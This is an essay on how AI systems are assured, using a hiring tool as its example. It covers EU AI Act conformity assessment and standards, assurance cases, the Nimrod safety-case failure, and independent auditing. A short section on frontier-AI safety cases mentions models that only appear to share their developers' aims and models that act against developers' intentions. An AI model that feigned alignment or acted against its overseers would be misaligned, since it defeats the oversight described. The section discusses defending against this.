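According to the preamble to the original Act, legislators let most Annex III providers check their own systems because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but not with the different risks these systems pose. Outside assessment was therefore to stay limited "at least in an initial phase". This implies that the EU began to regulate hiring tools before it had anyone competent to certify them. Starting slowly was sensible, because a fairness certificate from a body that mainly knows product safety would mislead more people than it helped. The Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems later.

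Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, argues that self-assessment leaves companies with too much power, because authorities see the provider's reasoning but applicants and the public do not. Applicants have some rights to transparency and explanation, but no right to know in advance which idea of fairness the provider chose or how much bias it thought acceptable. Finding bias therefore still depends on someone deciding to look for it. In her example from France, Facebook showed job advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers hadn't targeted either sex. The campaign group Global Witness found the pattern, and equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled in 2025 that it was discriminatory. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling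 and said that its algorithms are meant to reach the people most interested.

Anyone can test how Facebook delivers advertisements by buying one and seeing who gets it. An outsider would find it harder to run the same experiment on a tool behind an employer's application form, so the provider's file matters more there. Self-assessment at least forces the provider to create that file, and an authority can punish the provider for false statements in it. British law currently demands less of the same company. How much the EU rules deter false statements depends on how often authorities inspect the files, and they have no enforcement record under these rules yet.

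### Harmonised standards and the first one for AI

A harmonised standard should make that file easier to write and to judge. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to draft a standard in support of a law, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it finds that the standard does what the law needs. Following the standard brings no legal advantage until it is cited. After that, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses its own methods has to prove that they satisfy the Act, and a small company will rarely want to pay to do that.

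For AI, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write the standards. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent a first request in 2023, before the Act passed, and a revised one in 2025, covering the requirements for high-risk systems, quality management and conformity assessment.

The committee's work has so far produced one cited standard. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision to cite it. The standard sets out how providers in any sector should define, run and maintain a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout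 an AI system's life cycle, and links it mainly to Article 17.

If the hiring tool's provider follows EN 18286, authorities will presume that it has proper procedures for testing, record-keeping and handling complaints from regulators. The presumption doesn't cover whether the tool treats women and men alike. That question comes under Articles 9, 10 and 15, and the standards for those articles were still unfinished when the Commission cited EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's announcement that the standard "changes everything" is therefore an overstatement, since a company with excellent procedures can still sell a poor product. It was still reasonable to finish this standard first, because no one can trust a provider's test results without good procedures.

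The Commission had hoped to use existing international work, but it judged ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard around which UKAS built its British pilot, unsuitable for Article 17. It found that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in the purpose of the management system and in what they mean by "risk". ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will achieve its objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A provider could manage the risk of losing customers well and still pay little attention to applicants, who are not its customers. A certificate that helps to sell the hiring tool in Britain therefore gives the provider no presumption of conformity in the EU.

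General-purpose models, such as the large language model a provider might build the hiring tool on, fall under different rules. Their makers face no conformity assessment before release and put no CE mark on the model. The Commission's request for standards covers only high-risk systems, so these makers have a code of practice instead. They can use the code to show that they comply, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity, as the European Union's legislators confirmed in 2026. A provider that builds the hiring tool on someone else's model must still take the tool through the whole high-risk procedure. The model's maker must give the provider technical information but doesn't sign the provider's declaration. If companies in the same group make both the model and the tool, the Commission's AI Office will usually supervise the tool as well, in place of a national authority.

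### Why the dates moved

The hiring tool's provider originally had until 2 August 2026 to meet all these requirements, but the deadline is now 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, the deadline is 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the change. Accounts of its adoption give different dates because EU legislation passes in several steps. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, took its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, the date given in the official text. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

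The official reason for moving the date is that the standards were late, as were alternatives such as official guidance. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise providers and designate notified bodies. Under the old date, companies would have had to meet requirements like "sufficiently representative" with no agreed way to show that they had. Legislators judged that the added costs would outweigh the benefits.

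The delay deprived applicants of sixteen months of protection, though a duty that nobody knew how to check might not have protected them much. It also shows that the EU approach depends on standards as heavily as the British one does. The British government is waiting for standards before it vouches for assessors, and the EU waited for them before it applied its law. Unlike Britain, the EU now has a date for doing so. EN 18286 arrived less than fourteen months before that date, and the regulation requires the Commission to have the remaining support ready "in due time". In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that it might fill the gaps with guidance. It had no plans at that stage to write "common specifications", technical rules of its own that can replace missing standards.

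Notified bodies were scarce too. Even a body that has certified medical devices for decades needs a designation under the AI Act for the types of AI system it wants to assess. The 2026 regulation introduces codes for these types. The codes separate AI in products from biometric systems and record the underlying technology. To speed up the process, bodies can apply for designation under a product law and the AI Act together. Those that already hold a designation under a product law in Annex I may assess AI in such products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

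That stopgap expires in January 2028, about six months before the obligations for those products begin. It should help manufacturers who want an early assessment, but those who apply later will need a body that has completed the AI Act's own procedure. The late standards make the shortage worse for biometric systems, because without them the provider must use a notified body. The shortage doesn't affect the hiring tool, because its provider needs no outside body.

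The regulation clarifies that if a provider lawfully sells even one copy of the hiring tool before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. This may matter more to applicants than the delay itself. Recruitment software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for many products, but it gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027 and to describe later updates as minor.

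The regulation also moved the EU slightly closer to the British view. Machinery will now fall under its own sector's law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. For other products in Annex I, the Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where sector law already protects people equally well.

### Who writes the standards

Critics of the EU approach object that it leaves questions that engineering alone cannot settle, such as how much worse women may fare than men in a ranking, to CEN and CENELEC, private organisations that meet behind closed doors. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, took this objection to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that large technology companies dominate the drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and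 open the minutes to the public.

Case law partly supported the group. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it held that the public interest requires access to them. Yet in January 2025 the European Commission (2025) had told the group that it was "not responsible for the content" CEN and CENELEC produce, and that it could only endorse a finished standard or decline to. The critics have a good point if nobody accountable to voters is responsible for the content of a rule about discrimination.

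A year later the Commission gave the Ombudsman a much fuller answer. It accepted that it has to monitor the drafting in detail. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but do not take part in the drafting. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. The Commission can later refuse to cite a standard that falls short, and the European Parliament or any member state can object after citation. The Commission also thinks it reasonable for industry to take part, since companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards.

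The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that this review is more than a formality. But reviewers check a standard against the law, and the law contains little on fairness to check against. The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, which CEN and CENELEC opened for public comment in October 2026, illustrates this difficulty. Under the draft, as Napolitano describes it, the provider identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It chooses and justifies a measure of bias for each risk, sets its tolerances before testing, and records all this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. It must test the data and the system's outputs, but testing real-world outcomes is only recommended.

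For the hiring tool, the five-point limit would therefore come from the provider. The private standards body has declined to choose a definition of fairness and left that choice to the company that sells the product, so the objection can't be that it imposed its own idea of fairness on Europe. Two arguments support this approach. The right measure for ranking CVs may be wrong for detecting benefit fraud, and a provider that must set and justify its limit in advance can't pick a flattering one after seeing the results. But two rival hiring tools could then both carry the CE mark with different limits for the same gap.

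The Commission's own criteria will also be hard to apply to a standard on bias. Under the checklist for its reviews, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, permit reproducible tests and avoid interpreting the law. A bias standard that set one limit for everybody would be interpreting the law. If the standard instead leaves the limit to the provider, the Commission will have to decide whether a written justification is enough to keep the provider's choice from being arbitrary.

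The two sides disagree about who sits on the committee, and outsiders can't easily check. According to the Commission, a March 2025 questionnaire showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. "Independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and the complainant wanted to know whether they do. Groups representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment receive EU funding to follow the work. Small Business Standards leads the working group that hosts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, while the environmental group seems mostly to watch. The Commission acknowledges that such groups struggle with the cost and length of the process.

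On secrecy, the Commission replied that drafts have no legal effect, so the court's reasoning about access to finished standards doesn't extend to minutes and agendas. It added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. This is a fair argument for protecting draft text but a poor one for withholding the names of the experts' employers, which CEN and CENELEC don't sell. The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI providers. But it could ask for affiliations to be public without adopting that requirement.

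The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took the point about openness seriously. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November, and her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

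The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made a series of non-binding suggestions.

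The decision largely clears the Commission of neglecting its duties. It does not resolve the larger complaint that legislators were wrong to leave questions about discrimination to standards, because an ombudsman judges only whether an institution has behaved properly under the existing rules. The Commission could instead write common specifications itself. Its officials would at least answer to the Parliament for them, but they would have to choose a limit that the Parliament had avoided choosing, and do so without the industry experts who know how the systems work.

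Some of these rules may change under a reform of all European standard-setting that the Commission proposed in October 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The reform would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, clarify when common specifications can step in, and let other standards organisations contribute. The shorter timetable would suit providers who are waiting to learn how to comply, but consumer groups and trade unions, which already find it hard to keep up with the drafting, would have less time.

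## The argument-based view: a reasoned case from principle to evidence

Under the EU's draft standard on bias, the hiring tool's provider may set its own limit for the gap between women and men if it justifies that limit in writing. Supporters of the argument-based view think assurance depends mostly on how good such justifications are, so they want the provider to write out all of its reasoning and let others challenge it.

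Proponents of the argument-based view doubt that a checklist can connect an ethical principle to evidence. Suppose a checklist asks whether the provider has tested the tool for bias, and the provider ticks the box. An employer then knows that a test took place, but not why that test, on those CVs, is a reason to expect fair treatment for its own applicants. More questions would give the employer more facts, but somebody would still have to explain how those facts show that the tool is fair, and write the explanation down so that others can check it.

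Principles also conflict. If the provider reveals more about how the tool scores CVs, applicants can better understand a rejection, but they can also cheat more easily. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2024) argue in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* that such trade-offs mostly depend on context, and that technical standards may be inherently unable to settle them. In a written argument, the provider can also record the justification that, according to Mittelstadt, each step from principle to specification needs. Tests and standards still matter on this view. A bias audit, for example, can serve as evidence in the argument, as long as someone explains which claim it supports.

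### Where assurance cases come from and what goes into them

Engineers call such a written argument an assurance case, or a safety case if its main claim is about safety. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases formally began in the UK nuclear industry in 1965. The UK offshore oil industry adopted them after Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion. They suit industries where no set of rules could cover every design, because the law sets a goal and the operator has to explain why its particular plant or aircraft meets it.

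Many engineers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s. The notation builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal argument. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) illustrates his main idea with someone who hears a knock and concludes that a friend is very probably at the door. The knock supports that conclusion only because the friend was due at that time. Toulmin called this connecting reason a warrant, which the ticked box omits.

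An assurance case starts with a main claim and its context, including the version of the system, who uses it and where, and what any disputed words mean. The author divides the claim into sub-claims narrow enough for evidence to support or undermine. For each sub-claim, the author gives the evidence, the reason it supports the sub-claim, the assumptions behind that reason, and any known doubts. The conclusion is always defeasible, meaning new evidence can overturn it even if it was reasonable when written.

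### A small case for the hiring tool

Suppose the provider makes this top claim: "When this employer uses version 3 of the tool to shortlist applicants for office jobs, the tool does not put women at an unfair disadvantage." The context defines an unfair disadvantage as a shortlist rate for qualified women more than five percentage points below the rate for qualified men. The provider offers three sub-claims. (All the evidence is invented.)

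| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is within the limit. | Among past applicants whom recruiters had graded as qualified, the tool shortlists 270 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men, a gap of three points. | The CVs come from the same employer and the same kind of job. | The recruiters graded women and men by the same standard. |
| The five-point limit is defensible. | Minutes of a meeting at which recent applicants, recruiters and a discrimination lawyer compared several limits | People who could suffer the harm helped to choose the limit. | The applicants at the meeting resemble those who will apply. |
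| Recruiters correct bad rankings. | In a trial, the provider hid 50 strong CVs from women low in the ranking, and recruiters found 44. | The recruiters didn't know about the trial, so they worked as usual. | They have as much time in a busy month. |

An outside reviewer questions the first assumption. She asks two experienced recruiters to regrade the rejected CVs without seeing names or any other sign of the applicant's sex. They find 200 more qualified women and no more qualified men. The provider trained the tool on the old grades, so it ranks most of these women low too and shortlists only ten of them. The shortlisting rate for qualified women is now 280 out of 1,200, or 23.3%, against 30% for men. The gap is 6.7 points, so the first sub-claim is false and the top claim fails too.

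The provider had counted correctly but wrongly assumed that the old grades were fair. The reviewer could find the mistake quickly because the assumption was written next to the number. The mistake also casts doubt on the third sub-claim. Recruiters found most of the hidden CVs, but those were CVs that the provider considered strong. If today's recruiters undervalue the same women as their predecessors did, they won't pick those women out from the bottom of the list. The provider now has to retrain the tool on better grades or stop making the claim.

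### Building the case while building the system

Burr and Leslie extended this method from safety to ethics and called the result ethical assurance. They define it as using structured argument to give others reviewable assurance that the available evidence justifies a set of claims about a system's ethical properties. They object that many tools for documenting AI are used too late, after developers have made the important choices. In ethical assurance, the team therefore reflects on its goals, acts on them and justifies its actions throughout design, development and deployment.

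Their example is a hospital tool that sorts incoming patients by their risk of getting worse. "This tool is fair" is too vague for a top claim, so they propose, roughly, that healthcare professionals' use of the tool in a formal healthcare setting can help advance health equity. The project team works out what "health equity" means with patients and other affected people, then asks at each stage what could undermine it. During data analysis, for instance, the team might worry that people with poor access to doctors have incomplete records, and ask clinicians and social care workers who know the area to examine the data. Their findings become evidence. If the team later adjusts the model to make it fairer, it has to report that the adjustment worked and explain why it suits the purpose. Early reflection may also lead the team to abandon the project.

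Burr and Leslie propose building the assurance case in phases, an idea they take from safety engineering. The team first sketches the argument and the evidence it expects to need, fills in the sketch as the design develops, and updates the case once the system is in use. Burr and Leslie chose a simpler notation than the one safety engineers use so that people without technical training can take part. They want reusable templates to come mainly from finished cases and discussions with affected people, since a template imposed by experts would have less legitimacy.

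This is demanding for a small company. Burr and Leslie reply that a low-risk project needs only a brief case, and that much of the evidence comes from work the law or good practice already requires. Their reliance on participation raises another difficulty. In one example, they consider a fairness method legitimate because a representative group of experts and affected people chose it. That gives good reason to think the choice was fair to those people, but even in a well-run meeting, a group can choose a measure that misses the harm. In the hiring case, the panel debated the limit, but nobody asked who counted as qualified.

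### Who gains and who bears the risk

Porter and colleagues wrote a template for the argument in advance, which they expect affected people to help fill in and revise. It rests on the four principles of medical ethics, with transparency in a supporting role. The top claim is that using a particular system for its intended purpose and in its intended context will be ethically acceptable. By this they mean that no one affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it, a test based on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of social contract theory. The test requires an objection to be reasonable because anyone can object to anything. For example, a provider could not reasonably reject a safer design merely because it would earn less.

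The team makes three arguments about the people affected. Under beneficence, it shows which groups benefit, how likely the benefits are and how much they matter. Under non-maleficence, it does the same for harms, including discrimination. The argument about autonomy covers whether the system manipulates or deceives people, whether they can consent or opt out, whether someone can stop the system, and whether its outputs are based on reasons they would endorse. A hiring tool can fail the last test by scoring applicants on arbitrary features that they can't control.

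Each argument produces a table of groups, and the justice argument then compares them. For the hiring tool, the combined table might look like this.

| Group | Gain | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Sales | Lawsuits, a damaged reputation | None |
| Employer and its recruiters | Less time spent reading CVs | Missing good candidates | Recruiters may feel obliged to follow the ranking |
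| Applicants ranked near the top | An earlier interview | Misuse of their data | They can't opt out |
| Qualified applicants ranked too low | Perhaps a quicker reply | Losing a job they could have had | They can't opt out and may never learn why they failed |

The team first looks for unacceptable combinations. No group may bear risk without any benefit. A group that bears risk for a very small benefit must get more benefit or some other compensation, and nobody who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly limited. In Porter and colleagues' example of an imagined robo-taxi service, taxi drivers who might lose their jobs must get some benefit or meaningful compensation. If the team can't remove an unacceptable combination, it should not deploy the system. The last row of the hiring table fails this check. The employer might respond by letting any applicant opt out of the ranking and have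 a recruiter read their CV instead.

Next, the team asks whether the system would entrench existing inequality. The robo-taxis might make travel easier for most users but remain inaccessible to some disabled people. Finally, specialists from several fields meet the affected groups or their representatives. They go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles, and technical, legal and financial facts, adjusting the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. The philosopher John Rawls called this balance reflective equilibrium. An independent person, such as an ethicist, should stop the richest and loudest participants from dominating. Agreement on the robo-taxis might depend on retraining the drivers and publishing air-quality data.

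The main advantage of this procedure is that a few dozen women who were wrongly turned down, or people speaking for them, can reject the arrangement however much the employer saves. In an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, the time saved on thousands of CVs could outweigh the harm to those women.

Compensation is harder to accept when the harm is discrimination, since a quicker reply doesn't make up for losing a job because of one's sex. Porter and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating discriminatory bias under non-maleficence, so the team has to reduce it to a tolerable level before any bargaining starts. But they acknowledge that nobody has settled what level is tolerable, or how to measure many of the other harms and benefits. It is also unclear what happens if the groups never agree. They present the template as a conceptual model and say the next step is to try it on real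 systems.

### The Nimrod and the danger of paperwork

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they can be tempted to collect evidence that supports the claim and leave out the rest. A neat diagram may also make a weak argument look rigorous.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

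According to the summary of his findings in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the safety case became a paperwork exercise mainly because the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. Had they done the work properly, they would have found the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the exercise created a false sense of security and diverted resources from managing safety, which suggests that a bad safety case can be worse than none. Employers may make the same assumption about a hiring tool they have used for years without complaints, especially as rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain.

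Defenders reply that the Nimrod team followed the form of the method without really applying it. In his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Lord Cullen had said that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". Burr and Leslie likewise blame the culture of the organisations involved. There is some truth in this, but a method that works only in organisations with a good safety culture is least useful to those with a poor one, which need it most.

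A better reply is that someone other than the author should try to refute the argument, as the reviewer did with the hiring tool. Appointing an independent adviser isn't enough, since Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod, shared responsibility for the failure. The challenger needs time, access and a reason to look for faults, all of which depend partly on who chooses and pays the challenger. Burr and Leslie want affected people to be able to question the case too, with confidential details kept in a separate version that only auditors see.

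The author can also record counter-arguments in the case. If the provider has to list the best reasons for thinking that the tool is unfair, and answer each one, a reader can at least see which doubts the provider considered. A stronger version is a separate "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases renamed Risk Cases to change how their authors thought, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. The rejection is therefore little evidence against the newer idea of having a second team write a risk case alongside the safety case, which seems worth trying.

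Another objection is that nobody can say how much confidence a case deserves. If the reviewer were 90% sure of each of the three sub-claims about the hiring tool, and they were independent, the chance that all three are true would be about 73%. But her doubt about the old grades weakened two of them at once, so they aren't independent. The calculation also leaves out any sub-claim that everybody forgot. Porter and colleagues suggest recording uncertainty openly in their tables and weighing it in discussion. This is more honest than a made-up percentage, but an employer can't easily use it to choose between two tools with fairly convincing cases.

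Assurance cases have also not been shown to lead to better systems. Burr and Leslie concede that the evidence on safety cases is inconclusive, because the disasters that safety cases should prevent are rare and every industry writes its cases differently. Rarity wouldn't be a problem in hiring, where a large employer makes thousands of shortlisting decisions a year. Researchers could therefore compare hiring tools that have assurance cases with tools that don't.

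### Safety cases for advanced AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models are now the most active users of safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to write and share them, and to consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have drafted templates, including one for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyber attacks.

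Feakins and colleagues reviewed this work in March 2026 and found that it had adopted the name more than the method. They argue that most of the proposed cases focus on the moment of release and treat a model as safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Test results also have limits as evidence. In one of the templates, the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyber attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between, so the warrant is again missing.

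The argument-based alternative has been sketched for two dangers. One is that a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and the other is that it helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer would give evidence about what it did during development, at release and afterwards. In the weapons case, the developer can't remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds another safeguard. Someone in the company then formally accepts whatever risk remains, or pays for more work to reduce it.

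Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects more fundamentally that safety cases are bad for how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case does gather evidence about risk throughout development. This deals with the complaint about late, confirmatory paperwork but is less convincing about motive, because a company that has spent heavily on a model will still want the argument to end in approval. Feakins and colleagues also write as safety engineers who expect their field's methods to transfer to AI, though they accept that many of its quantitative techniques will be hard to apply to systems this unpredictable.

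OpenAI has since moved some way towards them on timing. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Developers would then make the safety argument during training rather than at release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which models act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify these guidelines.

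## The independence view: who chooses the assessor and what they may see

Supporters of the independence view would first ask who chose the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, who paid it and what it could see. They ask the same about a British market audit, an EU conformity assessment and an assurance case. They think an assessor who is hired by the provider, and sees only what the provider shows, mainly protects the provider.

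A provider that chooses its own assessor can get a favourable report without anyone lying. Suppose the hiring tool's true gap between women and men is six points, one over the fictional limit. Five honest assessors, each with a different set of test CVs, would measure it at 4.6, 5.4, 6.1, 6.7 and 7.2 points. Over the years the provider notices which firm tends to report low figures, and hires that one. Its report is accurate about its own test, but the employer never learns what the other four would have found. The provider can also narrow the scope of the assessment, for instance by leaving out disabled applicants. And since the provider awards next year's contract, the assessor has a reason to settle doubtful points in the provider's favour.

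The provider can then show the report to buyers, regulators and courts, and a rejected applicant has to argue against an expert. A weak audit could therefore leave applicants worse off than no audit. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes this danger as "audit-washing", in which powerful interests use audits to look accountable when they are not.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, described a less deliberate version in *The Audit Society* (1997), about the spread of auditing through public services and other parts of British life. Auditors often can't check directly whether a hospital or university does good work, so they check whether it has systems for controlling its work. The organisation then learns to produce the records that auditors look for. Power called such exercises "rituals of verification". An assessor could similarly confirm that the hiring tool's provider has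 a fairness policy, a committee and minutes of its meetings without finding out how many qualified women the tool turns down. Power interprets how institutions behave but doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Which AI audits changed anything

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, added cases from journalism, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and asked what the audits had changed.

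Journalists had the most effect. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, two American news organisations, helped bring about a settlement that required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements, and helped end the use of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, won an injunction against algorithmic welfare cuts in Idaho, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Birhane and colleagues found the consultancies' impact mostly unclear or unstated.

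In one of their cases, HireVue, which sells recruitment software, commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its tools for assessing early-career and campus applicants. HireVue defined the scope of the audit and how far its results would reach. The company later announced that it would stop using facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis and thought the audit was too general to support any specific demand.

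This is far from proof that commissioned audits fail. Consultancies often keep their work confidential, so there is no public record when a company fixes a fault after a private audit. Journalists often start from tips, so they investigate systems that somebody already suspects. Birhane has also carried out outside audits of training data, so the comparison isn't entirely disinterested. The review itself concludes that the type of auditor matters less than an audit's aims, scope and communication. But the client can influence all three in a commissioned audit, as HireVue did, so the finding still gives the independence view some support.

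*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) identified general weaknesses in algorithm audits' scope, independence, level of access, professionalism, and public disclosure of methods and results. The British programme has focused mostly on professionalism, although its consortium is also working out what information assessors need.

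### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from a randomised trial of industrial pollution audits in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

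The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

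In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly assigned all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, with 240 staying on the old system and 233 moving to the new one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeats received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

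The same colleges repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors didn't know that anyone might check their work. Of these auditors' readings, 29% falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The rate of false passes was 23 percentage points, or about 80%, lower under the new system.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at plants that hadn't chosen them, so the improvement didn't come simply from more honest firms joining the new system. Average pollution at plants under the new system was also 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, cut their pollution most.

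Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Other evidence from their data suggests that paying for accuracy had a separate effect. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor, and an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency without random assignment. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

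### What carries over to AI

The same incentives apply to the hiring tool's provider, which would like a favourable report, can choose among assessors and may prefer a cheap one. The trial also suggests that a better-qualified profession may not be enough. Gujarat's auditors were certified, faced limits on repeat work and could lose their licences. These controls were stricter than those Britain's planned voluntary code would impose.

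An assessor's work could be easier to check for an AI system than for a polluting plant. A plant's pollution varies from day to day, but a second assessor can run the same CVs through the same version of the hiring tool and should get nearly the same ranking. If every provider had to meet the five-point limit, a regulator could also look through a few hundred reports for a suspicious cluster of results at 4.8 or 4.9 points.

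The Gujarat researchers could define an accurate reading because each pollutant had a legal limit and standard methods of measurement. Accuracy is harder to define for the hiring tool. Two honest assessors may disagree about which applicants count as qualified, and nobody can pay them for accuracy until that is settled. If providers set their own limits, as the EU's draft standard on bias allows, there is also no common limit for reports to cluster under.

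Random assignment requires auditors who are interchangeable. In Gujarat, 42 firms did a standardised job in the first year, while AI assessors differ widely in what they can test. Gujarat's regulator could also close plants or cut off their electricity. Without such a penalty, a hiring tool's provider might not act on a truthful report.

And even a perfectly independent AI assessor can examine only what the provider makes available.

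### What an assessor may see

Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, the assessor can only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, and white-box access lets the assessor see everything inside it and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information around the model, such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. The last row of the table comes from the January 2026 proposal that introduced the AI Assurance Levels, described below.

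| Access | What the assessor of the hiring tool gets | What this can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (black-box) | Rankings for any CVs the assessor submits | The size of the gap on those CVs; that a particular fault exists | Faults that those CVs don't trigger |
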